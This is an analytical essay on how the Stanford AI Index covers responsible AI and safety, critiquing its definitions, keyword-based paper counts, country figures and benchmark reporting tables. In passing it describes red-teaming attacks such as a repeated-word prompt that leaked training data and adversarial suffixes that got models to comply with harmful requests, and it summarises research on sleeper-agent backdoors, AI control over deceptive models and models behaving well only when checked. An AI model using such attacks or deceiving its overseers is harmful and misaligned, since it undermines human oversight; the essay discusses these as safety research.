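# Responsible AI and Safety in the Stanford AI Index Report

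## What the AI Index is and how it came to cover safety

The AI Index is a yearly statistical report on artificial intelligence published by the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (Stanford HAI). Each edition presents charts and commentary on subjects such as research, technical performance, investment, education and law. The ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), appeared in April 2026 and runs to more than 380 pages. The third of its nine chapters is titled "Responsible AI", a term for practices that aim to make AI safe, fair, private, transparent and accountable, so safety is only part of what the chapter covers.

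Governments, companies and research institutions rely on the Index, according to Stanford HAI. Many of them probably read only the list of top takeaways at the front, where the sixth item in 2026 begins "Responsible AI is not keeping pace with AI capability". How much readers can trust that claim depends on what the Index counts as safety and who measures it, and both have changed a good deal since 2017.

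### Origin and yearly cycle

The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project in which panels of experts assess the state of AI at long intervals. Eric Horvitz, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and his wife Mary Horvitz founded and endowed the project around 2014. Its first report, on the likely effects of AI in cities by 2030, came out in autumn 2016. Russ Altman, the faculty director of AI100, said in Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* (2017) that the project wanted a more continuous set of metrics to supplement the panels' reviews.

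Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, conceived the Index and recruited its first steering committee. The committee included Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, then at MIT, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI. Shoham complained that people discussing AI were "flying blind" for lack of data. Stanford News compared the new index to gross domestic product and the S&P 500, which was a fair comparison for the first edition. That edition tracked at least 18 series, most of them measures of volume (papers, course enrolments, start-ups, job openings), along with tests of how close machines had come to human performance at tasks like recognising speech.

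Stanford News announced the launch of the AI Index on 30 November 2017, while *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an account of AI100 and its offshoots, dates the first report to December. Later editions moved to the spring, with the fourth published in March 2021. No edition is dated 2020, so the report published in April 2026 was the ninth, not the tenth.

Each edition mostly covers the previous calendar year, so the 2026 edition is largely about 2025, with a few figures from as late as March 2026. This lag matters more for safety than for topics such as the number of doctorates in computer science. The 2026 comparison of developers' safety tests covers models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and readers have to wait until the next spring for the same comparison of those models' successors. Stanford HAI releases the raw data behind its charts, so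 outsiders can check the arithmetic.

### Who steers it, who writes it and who supplies the data

The 2026 steering committee has eighteen members. Perrault chairs it with Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California, and most of the others hold university posts. Five members list a company as an affiliation: Clark (now at Anthropic), James Manyika (Google), Juan Carlos Niebles (Salesforce), Terah Lyons (JPMorgan Chase) and Shoham (AI21 Labs). Anthropic, Google and AI21 Labs develop language models that the responsible AI chapter scores or ranks.

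Companies have been involved since the first edition, when AI100 shared the cost with Google, Microsoft and Toutiao, a Chinese news platform. Clark has moved from OpenAI to Anthropic while on the committee, and Manyika was at the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy McKinsey's research arm, when Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) listed him as a member. *HAI Institute's latest AI Index Report covers 3 times as many data sets*, an article on the OECD's AI site, counted more than 35 sponsors and data contributors for the 2019 edition.

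A small staff does the day-to-day work. In 2026 Sha Sajadieh was lead and editor-in-chief and Loredana Fattorini was research manager, and the authors used ChatGPT and Claude to refine and copy-edit their drafts. The responsible AI chapter has had its own writers. Anka Reuel alone wrote the text and analysis for *Responsible AI* (2024) and *Responsible AI* (2025). The latest chapter, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), has eighteen named contributors, including five people from McKinsey but not Clark or Manyika.

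McKinsey is one of seven organisations that Stanford HAI thanks for data in 2026, along with the research group Epoch AI and firms such as LinkedIn and GitHub. It matters most for this chapter because it runs the company survey on responsible AI jointly with the Index. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in the survey's subject. For most of the chapter's other data, the staff draw on public databases and leaderboards or make their own counts. Some of those public sources have ties to Stanford. HELM Safety, a set of safety tests, comes from a Stanford research centre, and researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT created the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose about how they build, test and use their models.

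Stanford HAI calls the Index "an independent initiative". The phrase means that a committee from academia and industry leads the project within the university, not that the people involved have no stake. The 2026 introduction argues for neutral measurement because much of the data on AI comes from organisations with an interest in its success. Several of the committee members' employers also have that interest.

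Nothing in the published editions suggests that these ties have biased a result. In the 2026 table of safety tests, Anthropic's model has the most entries but the column for Google's model is empty, and anyone alleging favouritism would have to explain both. If industry members have any influence, it is more likely to be over what the Index counts. A table of which developers publish which tests depends on which tests someone chose to list, and a different list could give a different ranking. Readers therefore have reason to check how the Index builds each number, and the committee's membership matters less once they have done so.

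### Benchmarks, frontier models, red-teaming and system cards

A benchmark is a fixed public test on which every model answers the same questions and is scored the same way. Capability benchmarks test what a model can do. For example, SWE-bench Verified tests whether it can fix real software bugs. Responsible AI benchmarks test for a property that people want a model to have, or a hazard they want it to lack. For example, BBQ tests for social bias in answers, and WMDP tests for knowledge that would help someone build weapons.

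A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. The Index encountered this problem early. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) described how language systems had outgrown a test called GLUE and then quickly reached human level on SuperGLUE, the harder test researchers built to follow it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The Index also uses the term "foundation model" for general-purpose models that others build products on, whether or not they are at the frontier.

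Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave. In its simplest form, a person asks for something the model should refuse, such as instructions for a bomb. Programs can do it too, and some of the methods that work wouldn't occur to a person. Reuel featured two examples in 2024. In one, researchers told ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever, and it eventually output passages of its training data, including people's personal details. In the other, a program generated strings of nonsense characters that got several models to comply with harmful requests when added to the end of them.

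Developers usually report such work in a system card, also called a model card, which accompanies a new model and describes its testing, risks and safeguards. Each company decides what to include. Two models' scores on the same benchmark are roughly comparable, but two companies' red-teaming exercises seldom are, because the attackers, targets and definitions of success differ. This distinction underlies the Index's best-known safety finding, the reporting gap, which is that nearly all leading developers publish results on shared capability benchmarks but few do so on shared responsible AI benchmarks.

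### From "Societal Considerations" to "Responsible AI"

None of the measures that Stanford News listed for the 2017 edition concerned safety. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* says the Index was meant to track societal impact as well as the volume of activity and technological progress. But activity and progress were easier to count, and the second edition, AI Index (2018), described its mission as "tracking volumetric and technical progress". The shortcoming it stressed in the first edition was a heavy focus on North America.

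Stanford HAI's AI Index Report began covering ethics in 2019, in a chapter titled "Societal Considerations". The report identified which ethical challenges were mentioned in 59 documents of ethical principles, taken from a collection by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. It also included a similar analysis of global news coverage of AI and ethics, and a survey of AI uses that might serve the United Nations' development goals. The figures from the documents and news coverage show what organisations and newspapers were worried about in 2019, but not how any AI system behaved.

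The 2021 edition had a ten-page chapter called "Ethical Challenges of AI Applications". Its two highlights were again about how much attention AI ethics received. The first was that the number of AI conference papers with ethics-related words in their titles had grown since 2015, from a low base. The second was a list of the five news topics that had drawn the most notice in 2020, including Google's dismissal of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and the Vatican's plan for AI ethics.

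Stanford HAI listed "AI ethics lacks benchmarks and consensus" among the nine main takeaways of the 2021 edition. The staff had surveyed more than 140 readers about what to improve, and one of the areas identified was data on diversity and ethics. When they looked for such data, they found several areas where good information did not exist. The complaint at the centre of the later chapters is therefore at least five years old, although its content has shifted. There were few tests in 2021, but by the middle of the decade there were plenty, and the problem was that developers did not publish results on the same ones.

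The chapter was titled "Technical AI Ethics" in the 2022 and 2023 editions and has been titled "Responsible AI" since 2024. Reuel organised the 2024 chapter around four dimensions: privacy and data governance, transparency and explainability, security and safety, and fairness. That year the Index began to track systematically which responsible AI benchmarks the leading developers used, starting with a study of five flagship models. The chapter printed the study's results alongside scores from outside leaderboards, a count of incidents and a survey of companies. Most components of the present chapter date from that edition.

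The 2024 edition also dealt more directly than any other with extreme risks, meaning the possibility that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or threaten human survival. In Reuel's account, security and safety meant protecting AI systems from attack, limiting harm from deliberate or unintentional misuse, and addressing risks from the systems themselves, which ranged from false answers to "the potential dangers of advanced AI systems".

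The chapter is inconsistent about how seriously to take extreme AI risks. One of its nine highlights is headed "Extreme AI risks are difficult to analyze". Reuel wrote that scholars had spent the year arguing over whether to focus on present harms, such as algorithmic discrimination, or on long-term existential threats, and that it had become hard to tell which claims had a scientific basis and should inform policy. The highlight attributes this difficulty partly to present harms being tangible while existential threats are theoretical. The later section on safety gives extreme risks more weight. It argues that because nobody can guarantee they will never materialise, people should deal with present risks and also watch for future ones.

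The statistics in that section covered security and safety papers at six conferences and companies' answers about unreliable outputs and cybersecurity, rather than extreme risks. One featured study counted harmful answers from six chatbots, with totals from 3 for Meta's Llama 2 to 85 for the Chinese model ChatGLM2. The nearest thing to a measurement of the risks under debate was MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark for deception and ethical behaviour, but this was a summary of somebody else's paper and not a data series that the Index could update each year. The 2024 Index therefore included an opinion on the state of the debate about extreme risks but very little data on them.

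A year later, Reuel kept the four dimensions and most of the definition of security and safety, but replaced the reference to the dangers of advanced AI with the monitoring and management of "safety-critical AI systems". Engineers use that phrase for systems whose failure can injure people, such as flight controls or medical devices, so the new wording defines the concern by where a system operates rather than by how capable it is. None of the ten highlights in 2025 mentioned extreme risks.

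The 2025 chapter dropped the question of whether advanced AI might be dangerous in a way that other technology is not, but it added a section on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Reuel also named METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test models for dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour, while noting that they assess only selected models. At the front of the full volume, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) summed up the field with the sentence "The responsible AI ecosystem evolves—unevenly" and turned directly to incidents and the scarcity of standard evaluations.

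### The 2026 framework and its definition of safety

The 2026 chapter is 45 pages long and replaces the four dimensions with fourteen, in three layers.

| Layer | What it concerns | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Core function and behaviours | What AI systems should achieve | Validity and reliability; privacy; data stewardship; fairness and bias; transparency and auditability; explainability; autonomy and human agency; environmental sustainability; factuality and truthfulness |
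| System integrity and risk controls | How people manage risks technically and in operation | Security; safety; robustness |
| Governance, accountability and enforcement | Who is responsible, and how those affected can get redress | Accountability and liability; human oversight and contestability |

Stanford HAI describes three of these as new: autonomy and human agency, environmental sustainability, and human oversight and contestability. Each definition comes with reference documents, nearly all of them policy texts and management standards, such as the European Union's ethics guidelines, the OECD's AI principles and the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST. The framework therefore uses the vocabulary of regulators and compliance departments, which makes it useful to them, but it draws little on the technical literature on AI safety.

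The chapter's measurements do not yet follow the new framework. After covering incidents, benchmarks and companies, the chapter still has a section each for privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety, and its count of research papers uses the same four headings. Stanford HAI acknowledges that there is little data for mapping AI systems onto the new dimensions. Even under the old headings, the figures often describe something other than AI models. For privacy and much of fairness, the chapter relies on the Global Index on Responsible AI, which scores 138 countries on their laws, government programmes and civil society. Researchers in each country completed its questionnaire between November 2023 and February 2024, so the data was two years old when the 2026 edition came out.

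Of the three new dimensions, human agency has the most evidence in the chapter. Under its definition, AI systems should not unduly manipulate people, coerce them or take over their decisions. INTIMA, a benchmark of 368 prompts like those people send to chatbots they treat as companions, sorted the replies of four models by whether they encouraged the attachment, kept a boundary or did neither. It found that encouragement was more common than boundary-keeping. A second study examined more than 35,000 excerpts of conversations with Replika, a companion app, and identified six kinds of harm, from verbal abuse to violations of privacy. Stanford HAI observes that most safety frameworks deal with toxic or inaccurate outputs and have no category for harm that builds up over a relationship. Including human agency therefore widens the chapter's scope, though two studies are not much evidence for judging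 a trend.

Safety sits in the second layer. Under its definition, the people responsible for a system should write down how it normally behaves and what it affects. They should then work out what could push it outside those limits and what harm that could do to people's bodies or minds, the environment, political systems or human rights. They need ways to notice when this happens, contain it and repair the damage, and someone must be responsible for overseeing all of this. Stanford HAI gives the example of an industrial control system that its operators test under simulated attacks and sensor failures, and that hands over to manual control when readings stray too far from normal.

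The framework covers some concerns of alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, but mostly outside its entry for safety. It places misuse under security, manipulation under human agency, and honesty about uncertainty under factuality. Robustness covers how a system behaves in conditions unlike those in its training. Human oversight includes the power to override a decision, but the example given is an employer who uses software to screen job applicants and must have a person review every rejection. That example addresses the employer's accountability, while an alignment researcher would also ask whether the software might resist being overridden.

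None of the fourteen definitions mentions that possibility. They also leave out the related possibilities of a model acquiring goals nobody gave it, deceiving the people who test it, or seeking power and resources, and the loss of human control that could follow. The chapter mentions "alignment testing" in passing, as something developers do internally. Its description of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that help states understand and manage the risks of advanced AI, comes closest to the language of 2024.

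The definition logically covers these things without naming them. A model that deceives its overseers has left the bounds of normal behaviour, and "risk to political systems" is broad enough to include much of what worries people about advanced AI. But the method is hard to apply in practice because it starts from a specification of normal behaviour. An engineer can write one for a factory control system, but nobody has a complete one for a general-purpose model that drafts contracts and debugs software. The method also relies on detecting departures from the norm, which fails if a model behaves well only while someone is checking.

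The definition also matches what the chapter measures. Its section on security and safety maps the safety institutes by country and reports benchmark scores, which mostly show how reliably models refuse harmful requests and how much that reliability drops when someone deliberately tries to get around their refusals. A model could improve on all of those scores while its tendency to deceive its testers stayed the same or got worse.

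## Counting responsible AI papers

The 2021 edition of the AI Index counted conference papers with ethics-related words in their titles, and the current responsible AI chapter uses a more elaborate version of that measure. The current series starts at 329 responsible AI papers in 2019 and reaches 992 in 2023, 1,278 in 2024 and 1,521 in 2025. Stanford HAI treats the count as a signal of researchers' attention to the subject and describes its growth as consistent, but most of that growth comes from the conferences getting bigger.

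### How the staff make the number

The staff start with six conferences. AAAI, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS are large and cover all of AI, while AIES (on AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) are small and specialised. The staff collect papers from the conferences' websites or repositories and search them for keywords on four lists: fairness and bias, privacy and data governance, security, and transparency and explainability. Each paper is then checked to confirm that it belongs in the category the search assigned. A paper can belong to several categories but counts only once in the total.

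In the charts, the security category is labelled "security and safety". Reuel printed its list in the appendix to the 2025 chapter, and it has fifteen terms:

- broad words: safety, security, attacks, audits
- attempts to break or fool a model: red teaming, adversarial attack, adversarial learning
- computer security: cybersecurity, threat detection, fraud detection, ethical hacking, vulnerability assessment, forensic analysis, security ethics
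- AI incident

There is no term for alignment, deception or human oversight of AI systems. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is on the transparency list, although many safety researchers consider it central to their field. Machine unlearning, which removes knowledge from a trained model, is on the privacy list, although researchers also use it to remove knowledge that would help someone build weapons. Fraud detection is an odd inclusion, because using AI to spot stolen bank cards has little to do with whether the AI itself is safe.

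The 2026 appendix has the same keyword lists, but Stanford HAI changed how it verified the papers' categories. In 2025, people checked every paper. In 2026, they checked only papers that matched the most ambiguous keywords, and a language model judged the rest from their titles and abstracts. Stanford HAI gives "bias" as an example of an ambiguous keyword, but the printed lists include it only within longer phrases such as "bias detection", so the lists the staff used may differ a little from the published ones.

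The new check seems to apply only to papers from 2025. The figures for 2019 to 2024 are identical in the two editions, and a model relabelling those papers would be unlikely to reproduce them exactly. The 19% rise in 2025 therefore compares 2024 papers, which people checked, with 2025 papers, which a model partly checked. Stanford HAI has not published a test of how well the two methods agree, so the change could have raised or lowered the count.

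Either kind of check can remove papers that the search caught by mistake, but not recover papers that it missed. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, gives a rough idea of how many it misses. Nearly all of the conference's papers ought to qualify as responsible AI, yet the method finds only 67% of them. At AIES it finds 55%. Some of the missed papers probably deal with subjects outside the four categories, such as labour or the environment. Even so, relevant papers should be easiest to find at these two conferences.

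### Running alignment papers through the list

Neither appendix specifies whether the staff search titles, abstracts or whole papers. The choice matters a great deal for safety research, as a few well-known papers from the six conferences show.

Some papers qualify on their titles alone. HarmBench, a 2024 ICML paper on testing models with automated attacks, has "red teaming" in its title. Qi and colleagues' *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (ICLR 2025) has "safety". So does *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion* (ICML 2024), in which Greenblatt and colleagues tested ways of getting useful work from a model that may be trying to deceive its operators. The list has no word for that paper's subject, but the paper qualifies because "safety" is in its subtitle.

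Other papers pass only if the search includes abstracts. In 2025, Reuel featured two papers on the risks of AI agents. One uses a language model to simulate the tools an agent would have, so that researchers can look for dangerous behaviour with little effort. The other, *Agent Smith*, describes how a single image can corrupt a large population of agents that talk to each other. Neither title contains a security keyword ("jailbreak" is not on the list), but both abstracts mention safety. The title of the paper that introduced WMDP, the test of weapons-related knowledge, also has no exact match, but its abstract mentions cybersecurity.

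A third group fails on both title and abstract, and not only on the security list but on all four:

- Ouyang and colleagues' *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (NeurIPS 2022), which set out the training method that OpenAI adapted for ChatGPT
- Turner and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (NeurIPS 2021), a mathematical argument that many goals give an agent reason to keep its options open
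- Langosco and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2022), which shows agents competently pursuing the wrong goal in unfamiliar settings
- Burns and colleagues' *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (ICML 2024), on whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model

The abstract of the last one refers to "safe outputs", which a search for "safety" does not match.

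If the staff search whole papers, all of these would probably pass, but so would a huge number of papers that mention safety once in a closing paragraph, and the check would have to do nearly all the filtering. Ten famous papers can't provide an error rate, but they suggest that a paper's vocabulary matters more than its subject. The count includes papers described as safety research but often misses papers on the same problems that use the language of reinforcement learning. If authors put "safety" in their abstracts more often because the word has become fashionable, the count will rise even if their research hasn't changed.

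### Categories that overlap

The counts for the four categories add up to 1,756 in 2025, which is 235 more than the total number of papers, because some papers belong to more than one category. If no paper belonged to three or four, 235 papers (15%) belonged to two. In 2019 the excess was 18 papers, or about 5%. Part of the growth in each category therefore comes from papers that are also counted in another.

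Security and safety had 276 papers in 2023, 521 in 2024 and 641 in 2025. Stanford HAI writes that it "has become the largest and fastest growing area" of responsible AI research. It is the largest, but it was also the largest in 2019, with 162 papers. It has added more papers since then than any other category, yet in proportional terms it has grown the least:

| Category | 2019 | 2025 | Growth |
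|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | 57 | 462 | 8.1 times |
| Privacy and data governance | 39 | 248 | 6.4 times |
| Transparency and explainability | 89 | 405 | 4.6 times |
| Security and safety | 162 | 641 | 4.0 times |

Privacy also grew faster than security and safety between 2024 and 2025, by 33% against 23%.

The number of papers in each category varies considerably from year to year. Security and safety papers fell slightly in 2023 and nearly doubled in 2024. Fairness papers also nearly doubled in 2024, from 212 to 408, while privacy and transparency papers both declined. Reuel took the rise in fairness papers as a sign of growing academic interest. The surge in safety papers is plausible because research begun after the release of ChatGPT was reaching conferences in 2024. The rise in fairness papers that year is harder to explain. With keyword counts of only a few hundred papers,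 it seems unwise to draw strong conclusions from any single year's change.

### What the growth reflects

Stanford HAI gives the share of responsible AI papers at each conference but not the number of papers each conference accepted. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how AI research treats anti-Black racism, lists accepted main-track papers by conference and year. Multiplying those figures by the Index's percentages gives 1,297 responsible AI papers for 2024 and 1,482 for 2025. Both are within 3% of the published totals, so the two sources are consistent enough to compare.

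| Conference | Papers accepted, 2024 | Papers accepted, 2025 | Responsible AI share, 2024 | Responsible AI share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 2,517 | 3,182 | 13.36% | 8.00% |
| AIES | 150 | 238 | 63.33% | 54.68% |
| FAccT | 167 | 206 | 69.14% | 67.43% |
| ICLR | 2,260 | 3,703 | 7.56% | 7.62% |
| ICML | 2,610 | 3,330 | 8.24% | 7.65% |
| NeurIPS | 4,034 | 5,286 | 9.02% | 7.98% |

Responsible AI's share of accepted papers fell at five of the six conferences and barely changed at ICLR. Together the conferences accepted 36% more papers in 2025 than in 2024, while the number of responsible AI papers rose by 19%. If responsible AI had kept its 2024 share, there would have been about 1,740 such papers in 2025 instead of 1,521.

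A conference can raise the count by accepting more papers, without any shift in researchers' interests. ICLR accepted 64% more papers in 2025 than in 2024, while its responsible AI share stayed the same to within a tenth of a percentage point. It therefore contributed roughly 110 more responsible AI papers, nearly half of the year's total increase of 243.

Silva's figures go back to 2020, which allows the same calculation for a longer period.

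| Year | Papers accepted at the six conferences | Responsible AI papers | Share | Security and safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,417 | 489 | 9.0% | 168 | 3.1% |
| 2021 | 6,253 | 644 | 10.3% | 215 | 3.4% |
| 2022 | 6,646 | 696 | 10.5% | 285 | 4.3% |
| 2023 | 8,580 | 992 | 11.6% | 276 | 3.2% |
| 2024 | 11,738 | 1,278 | 10.9% | 521 | 4.4% |
| 2025 | 15,945 | 1,521 | 9.5% | 641 | 4.0% |

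Between 2020 and 2025, the number of responsible AI papers slightly more than tripled, while the total number of accepted papers slightly less than tripled. Responsible AI's share of accepted papers rose until 2023 and has since lost most of that gain. The share on security and safety grew somewhat more, from 3.1% to 4.0%, though it also slipped in 2025.

The conferences were already growing before this series began. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted papers at five leading conferences, four of them also on the Index's list, and found that the total rose tenfold, from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024. Almost any topic with a stable share of AI research would show large growth in its paper count over those years.

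Stanford HAI says responsible AI remains a small share of work at the general conferences, at about 8%, and describes that share as flat since 2019 apart from the fall at AAAI. That doesn't match the previous edition, in which Reuel reported that between 2023 and 2024 the share dropped from 13.8% to 9.0% at NeurIPS and rose from 3.4% to 8.2% at ICML. "Flat" may fairly describe the long-run average, but the shares at individual conferences have changed a lot.

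The count shows how much new work on responsible AI appears each year, and it rose from 489 papers to 1,521. The share is a better guide to whether the field is giving the subject more of its attention, and by the Index's figures it was lower in 2025 than in 2023.

### The country figures

Reuel reported that the United States had 669 responsible AI papers in 2024, China 268 and Germany 80. A year later, Stanford HAI counted 788 US papers and 322 Chinese papers for 2024, although the worldwide total for that year was still 1,278. It ranked China first for 2025 with 812 papers and the United States second with 394.

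Neither edition explains the revision. The 2026 chapter refers readers to a chart for the new 2024 figures, but the chart is a map of totals for 2019 to 2025. The appendices do not describe how the staff assign papers to countries. The staff evidently credit a paper to every country represented among its authors, since the counts for the ten leading countries in 2025 add up to 1,811 papers, 290 more than the worldwide total. Both revised figures are higher by a similar proportion (18% for the United States and 20% for China), perhaps because the record of authors' affiliations became more complete, but that is a guess. The staff may also have changed. Reuel thanked Andrew Shi for leading the analysis in 2025, and the 2026 chapter does not name him as a contributor.

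The reversal in 2025 is more puzzling than the revision. In the later figures, the United States contributed to 62% of the papers in 2024 and 26% in 2025, while China went from 25% to 53%. The American count fell by exactly half, from 788 to 394, although the conferences grew by more than a third that year. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's lead in AI publications and citations overall. That lead might explain why China ranks first, but not how its share could double in one year.

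Data from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research in many fields, offer a partial comparison. ETO's *AI safety* page shows that output of English-language articles grew by 365% in China and 66% in the United States from 2019 to 2024. China was catching up quickly, but its growth averaged about 36% a year, while the Index's figure is 152% in a single year. Over the whole period, ETO found far more articles with American authors (11,829) than with Chinese ones (6,772), and its data end before the year of the reversal.

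ETO's figures also show how much country shares can depend on record-keeping. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that 30% of safety articles from 2018 to 2023 had American authors, while the newer page, which covers 2019 to 2024, gives 21%. Five of the six years overlap, so a change in who does the research can't explain much of the difference. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors' affiliations, which is a likely cause.

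Something similar could have happened at Stanford. The figures could reflect a real surge in Chinese papers, a change of method or an error, and the published material doesn't show which. Until Stanford HAI explains the figures, the claim that China overtook the United States in responsible AI research in 2025 needs confirmation from another source.

### Other counts of safety research

Several other groups have counted safety papers, and their definitions vary so much that the counts can differ by a factor of ten or more.

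ETO has one of the broadest definitions of AI safety. Its *How we define AI safety* includes research on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real conditions with minimal harmful side effects. This covers alignment, robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. The definition excludes most work on privacy. It also excludes the use of AI against problems that exist independently of AI, such as crime, so many papers on fraud detection would not qualify. ETO's "AI safety" is therefore close to the Index's "responsible AI" without privacy.

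To apply the definition, analysts labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules, many of them based on keywords, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time. It used the rules to label a larger set of articles and trained a classifier on the result. ETO warns that the classifier makes mistakes and that all its figures are estimates. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* put the total at about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, and the next update put it at about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. Annual output of safety articles grew by 312% over the second period, but they were still only about 2% of all AI research. This share is lower than the Index's 9.5% mainly because ETO compares safety with English-language AI articles of every kind, in journals and conferences of every rank.

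Silva used a much narrower definition, which covered only research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. A language model read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences and assigned each paper to one category. The share of papers classed as safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking the share classed as ethics.

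*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, took a similar approach to three of the Index's conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onwards, including those from ICLR and ICML 2026. The share classified as safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, combined the two methods. They compiled 114 keywords for safety and 102 for ethics from surveys of each field, compared with fifteen terms in the Index's security list. They then had a language model judge the papers that matched.

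| Count | Papers searched | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Six conferences, 2019–2025 | Keywords, then a check by people or a language model | 641 security and safety papers in 2025, about 4.0% |
| Silva | 69,290 papers, ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Language model | 2,182 safety papers; 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 55,794 papers, three conferences, 2019–2026 | Language model | 2,328 safety papers; 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 |
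| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 papers, twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | Keywords, then a language model | 2,874 papers on safety, 2,959 on ethics, 609 on both |
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | Trained classifier | About 45,000 safety articles, roughly 2% |

The disagreement over growth comes largely from different starting points. The Index has 162 security and safety papers in 2019, while the forum post has nine. The post covers three conferences instead of six, but that can account for only part of the gap. Many security papers at the time were about fooling image classifiers and other narrow systems. The Index includes these papers, and the post leaves them out unless they bear on frontier systems. The two series therefore measure different things. Research on attacks and defences was well established by 2019 and has grown a little faster than the conferences, but research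 on the safety of highly capable models has grown from almost nothing.

The forum post's breakdown by topic also includes five topics that have no keyword of their own on the Index's security list. Interpretability is the largest topic overall, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Scalable oversight, which is about supervising systems that people can't easily check, has 164, scheming and deception has 34, and control has 9. Together, these five topics make up 57% of the safety papers. Some of these papers will have matched on the word "safety", and the interpretability papers should appear under transparency, but readers can't work out from the Index how much research there is on any of these topics.

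Silva and the forum post both report a steep rise, though their views of the field differ greatly. Silva argues that safety research neglects racism and other present harms, while the forum post comes from people who want to help direct that research. Their agreement is only partly reassuring, because both relied on language models and similar definitions. Also, few papers from before highly capable models existed will fit a definition built around the risks of those models. The number of papers has probably risen, but the exact multiple means little.

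Roytburg and Miller's results raise a different objection to the Index's total, which combines two largely separate research communities, safety and ethics. Only about 9% of the papers they found matched keywords for both, and 83% of collaborations were between authors from the same community. The total can therefore stay stable during a large shift from one community to the other, which is what Silva found.

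### Work that never reaches these conferences

The Index's six conferences don't include ACL, EMNLP or NAACL, the main conferences for language research, where much research on language models appears. These three accepted 4,200 papers in 2025, by Silva's count. Reuel noted a similar gap for privacy, since privacy specialists often publish at security conferences.

A larger omission, which most of the rival counts share, is work never submitted to a conference. The forum post acknowledges that workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts make up a large part of safety research. It found only nine papers on control and five on "model organisms" (models deliberately trained to have a fault so that researchers can study it), though both areas are active outside the conferences. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Roytburg and Miller credit with turning philosophical worries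 into a technical research agenda, came out as a preprint. So did *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to behave well until they saw a trigger, and found that standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour.

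## Which developers report which safety benchmarks

The responsible AI chapter has two tables comparing which benchmark results frontier model developers have published, one for capability benchmarks and one for responsible AI benchmarks. Each table lists leading models across the top and benchmarks down the side. A tick means that the developer published a result for that model on that benchmark.

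The tables in every edition since 2024 show a reporting gap, with most capability cells ticked and most responsible AI cells empty. Stanford HAI doesn't print totals, but readers can easily count the ticks.

| Edition | Models | Capability cells with a tick | Responsible AI cells with a tick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 35 of 45 (78%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| 2025 | 7 | 34 of 42 (81%) | 17 of 63 (27%) |
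| 2026 | 7 | 36 of 63 (57%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |

A tick means that the developer reported a result for that benchmark. A model that did poorly on a bias test gets the same tick as one that did well, so the tables don't show which models are safer.

In 18 of the 19 model columns across the three editions, the developer reported a larger share of the capability benchmarks than of the responsible AI benchmarks. The exception is Grok 4.1, which has no ticks in either 2026 table. It is much harder to tell whether safety reporting has declined. Much of the fall from 17 responsible AI ticks to 5 comes from which models and tests the staff put in the tables, and at least three ticks are missing by mistake.

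### The tables from 2024 to 2026

For the 2024 edition, the staff chose one flagship model from each of five developers: OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's Gemini and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. The capability table listed nine benchmarks, including MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, and GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B had ticks for all nine, and Claude 2 had the fewest, with four.

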